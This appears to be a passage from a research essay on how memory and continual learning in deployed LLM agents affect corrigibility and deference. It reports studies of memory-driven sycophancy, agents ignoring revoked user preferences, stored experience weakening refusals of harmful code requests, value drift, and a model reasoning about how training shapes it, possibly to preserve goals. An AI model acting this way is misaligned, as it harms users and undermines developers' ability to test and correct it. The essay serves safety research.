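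Here, learning during deployment made an agent ask more, though nothing suggests it had become less sure of what users wanted. A reward that penalised delays could just as easily train a model to stop asking while it was still unsure. The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain an agent is about users' preferences, especially if it learns through rewards.

### What stored memory does to asking

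Experiments can hold the task and the settings fixed and vary only what the assistant remembers. *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), for example, compares an agent with memory to the same agent without it over a series of sessions with real people. It reports that the agent with memory needed fewer turns to satisfy its users, and that its advantage grew from session to session, although its memory still missed some of their preferences. A shorter conversation may contain fewer questions from the agent, fewer corrections from the user, or both, so the drop in turns alone doesn't show that the agent asked less.

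Developers may also teach assistants that good memory means not asking. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, reserves its top mark for answers that use a person's history "without uncertainty and additional requests". A correct answer that expresses doubt gets a lower mark. This is reasonable if the history settles the question, but training a model to score well on such tests might make it sound sure, and ask less, even when the history doesn't settle it.

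Memory can also be a reason to ask more. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) describes web agents that ask questions during one task for the benefit of later ones. Suppose asking Harriet whether she minds early flights takes time she values at 1, and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.2. An assistant that remembers her answer should ask if she is likely to make more than five bookings, but one that forgets it after each booking shouldn't ask. So an assistant with memory may have good reason to ask many questions at first and few later, and the later drop in questions would be a benefit of having asked early.

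None of these studies establishes that agents ask less because they have become less uncertain about users' preferences. To test that, an experimenter would have to measure an agent's uncertainty, then change it while keeping everything else the same. For example, one copy of Robbie could receive notes on Harriet's taste in hotels, and another could receive equally long notes on her taste in food. If the first copy asked fewer questions about hotels than the second, the likely cause would be the content of the notes, because both copies would have the same settings, training and amount of context. The experimenter would also need to check that the first copy was less uncertain about her taste in hotels, since it might have learned to treat any relevant note as permission to go ahead. Laboratory measures of confidence could be used for this, but the field data on asking don't include them.

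### Agreeing with the user and ignoring a retraction

An assistant that remembers a user may defer to them too much in one respect and too little in another. Deferring too much is called sycophancy, which means putting agreement with the user above correctness. *PersistBench* (2026) applies the term to cases where a stored belief or personal attribute sways an answer that should have been neutral and factual. *OP-Bench* (2026) adds cases where an assistant confirms something the user remembers but that isn't in the assistant's stored memory.

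*Recalling Too Well* (2026) compares models that use a memory system with models that read the earlier conversation directly. Across three memory systems and five models, memory increased sycophancy, and the step that extracts notes from the conversation accounted for a substantial part of the increase. One plausible reason is that short notes include a person's opinion but omit their doubts about it. Robbie might record "thinks the airport hotel is the safest" when Harriet had only wondered aloud whether it was.

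The effect isn't universal. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement in several models, but not in Llama 4 Scout, perhaps because that model was bad at building profiles. Context about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT 5.1 either, although other ways of personalising the model might.

Sycophantic agreement with someone's remembered opinions is different from accepting their correction, though it can look like deference. Such agreement may even make correction less likely. If Robbie recommends the airport hotel because Harriet once seemed to favour it, she may take his recommendation as independent support and approve. He then learns little from her approval, because it partly repeats what was already in his notes.

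The opposite failure is more worrying for corrigibility. *HabitusMem* (2026) tests whether agents keep up with preferences that change or apply only in some circumstances. In ten of its questions, the user has taken back an earlier preference. The memory system marked the preference as revoked, but one agent answered only one of these questions correctly, and the other answered two.

These agents had the correction in their notes and still didn't act on it. With only ten questions of each kind, the exact rates are unreliable, but the failure is large enough to matter. The agents seem to have simply used the old note badly. The theory of fading deference predicts a different failure, in which a confident agent weighs an order against strong evidence and overrules it. A developer might get better results by deleting revoked preferences than by labelling them, but would lose the record that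 the user had changed their mind.

### Experience that weakens refusals

Some agents save lessons from their own work and use them on later tasks. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested whether such lessons could undo safety training. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B attempted tasks and drew strategies from them. The experimenters then put those strategies in its context and asked it to write harmful code. Its refusal rate fell by 45 per cent, and the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another test, models given a memory of past successes and failures behaved unsafely in some cases, although none had done so without the memory.

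*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a consistent decline in safety over as many as 800 steps, even when agents learned from benign experience. Adding experiences of refusing harmful requests reduced the unsafe behaviour but also made the agents refuse requests they should have accepted. Part of the reason for the decline may be that tasks an agent completes successfully contain many examples of carrying on and few of stopping.

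These experiments measure how often agents refuse harmful instructions, not whether they accept correction. An agent that refuses less obeys its current user more, but it departs further from what its developers taught it. The results show that accumulated text can weaken a trained disposition, so it might also weaken trained corrigibility. They don't establish that it would, because an agent could become more willing to write malicious code and still stop whenever someone told it to.

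### How continual learning could change an agent's values

As well as refusing less, an agent might come to have different values. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 sequence of forum posts by Subramani, Arike and colleagues, examines language-model agents that keep learning during deployment, through text or weight updates. One post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this learning could change an agent's values.

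The first is training on tasks that nobody selected for safety. Before release, developers can remove tasks that reward bad behaviour. After release, an agent learns from whatever work its users give it, and becomes more like an agent that does well at it. People change this way too. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and salespeople often become better at manipulation. Similarly, a job that rewards finished work and penalises delays might favour an agent that doesn't wait for permission.

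The second route is reflection whose conclusions persist. An agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest will meet cases in which these aims conflict, and may resolve them by ranking one aim above the others. It may also come to treat its values as examples of a simpler principle, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. An agent with lasting memory can save such conclusions and build on them. This makes Yudkowsky's worry that a capable system might reconsider the principle of corrigibility more pressing. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that several researchers disagree with them about how readily agents will reflect on their goals.

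The third route is shared memory. Several copies of Claude Code can already work from one file of instructions, and future agents may share memories or weight updates more widely. One copy's conclusions could then influence all the others. Alex Mallen, whose argument the post cites, expects values that involve gaining long-term influence to spread most easily, because an agent that holds them has a motive to pass them on. The routes can also combine. For example, an agent might pick up a bad habit while working, turn it into a general principle by reflecting on it, and save the principle where other copies will read it.

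None of these routes requires an agent to become surer of what people want. Robbie could remain unsure of Harriet's preferences yet come to care less about satisfying them. The incentive to defer, Δ, assumes that he and Harriet share a reward, so it would no longer describe his reasons for acting, and keeping him uncertain would not help preserve his corrigibility.

The arguments for these routes rely mostly on analogy and early examples. The risk is greatest when developers can't read what the agent has learned or limit how far it drifts from the version they tested. Subramani and colleagues think companies are somewhat unlikely to publicly release agents whose updates are unlimited and unreadable. They also point out that continual learning could let developers correct a deployed agent quickly. To limit drift, they suggest regularly training the agent in its intended character.

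A model may also consider how training will change it. Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research, an AI safety company, describe this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. During standard tests that didn't mention training, the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that a misaligned action now might be reinforced and make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Højmark and Newman suspect that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn rewards in training.

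GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that it believed its developers intended, so the observation concerns presumed goals rather than uncertainty about preferences. It is still relevant to Arbital's argument that an agent might resist correction early because it foresees what it will later become, since that argument depends on the agent looking beyond its current task. But GLM-5.3 showed no sign of resisting in order to learn what people want. Højmark and Newman warn that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

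### Tests of a model that keeps changing

Developers usually learn about such problems by testing a model before release. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that this method assumes the weights stay fixed. The developer trains a model, freezes its weights, tests it and releases it, so the results apply until the next version arrives. If the weights keep changing during use, the results describe a model that people are no longer using.

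Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes a test of whether it refuses dangerous requests. After release, some users object to its refusals and explain that they are security professionals, and many of them are telling the truth. If CodeBot learns from user satisfaction, it learns that an objection usually means the request was legitimate, and it gradually refuses less, even though nobody has attacked it. The same process could lead it to ask fewer questions, since users who approve nearly everything it asks about would teach it that asking rarely changes anything.

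The Oxford initiative treats stored memory separately from weights because memory is easier to repair. The difference seems to matter less for testing, because in the experiments on accumulated experience, models that were safe without memory became unsafe with it even though their weights stayed the same. Testing the models without memory would have missed the problem.

In January 2026, the initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached frontier models and was probably some way off. Composer's five-hour cycle is a step towards it, although Cursor still tests each version before releasing it. Such tests would detect a loss of deference only if they included situations where the model should ask or yield.

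Testing more often has its own difficulties. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2026 talk, Chan notes that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a model could adapt to tests it meets repeatedly, particularly if it learns from the results. Subramani and colleagues also doubt that evaluators can easily reproduce the chains of events that build up in an agent's memory over months of work, even though they can fill a test agent's memory with as much text as a real one would have. To find out whether Robbie would still accept a refusal from Harriet after a year together, evaluators would need that year's records or a convincing imitation of them.
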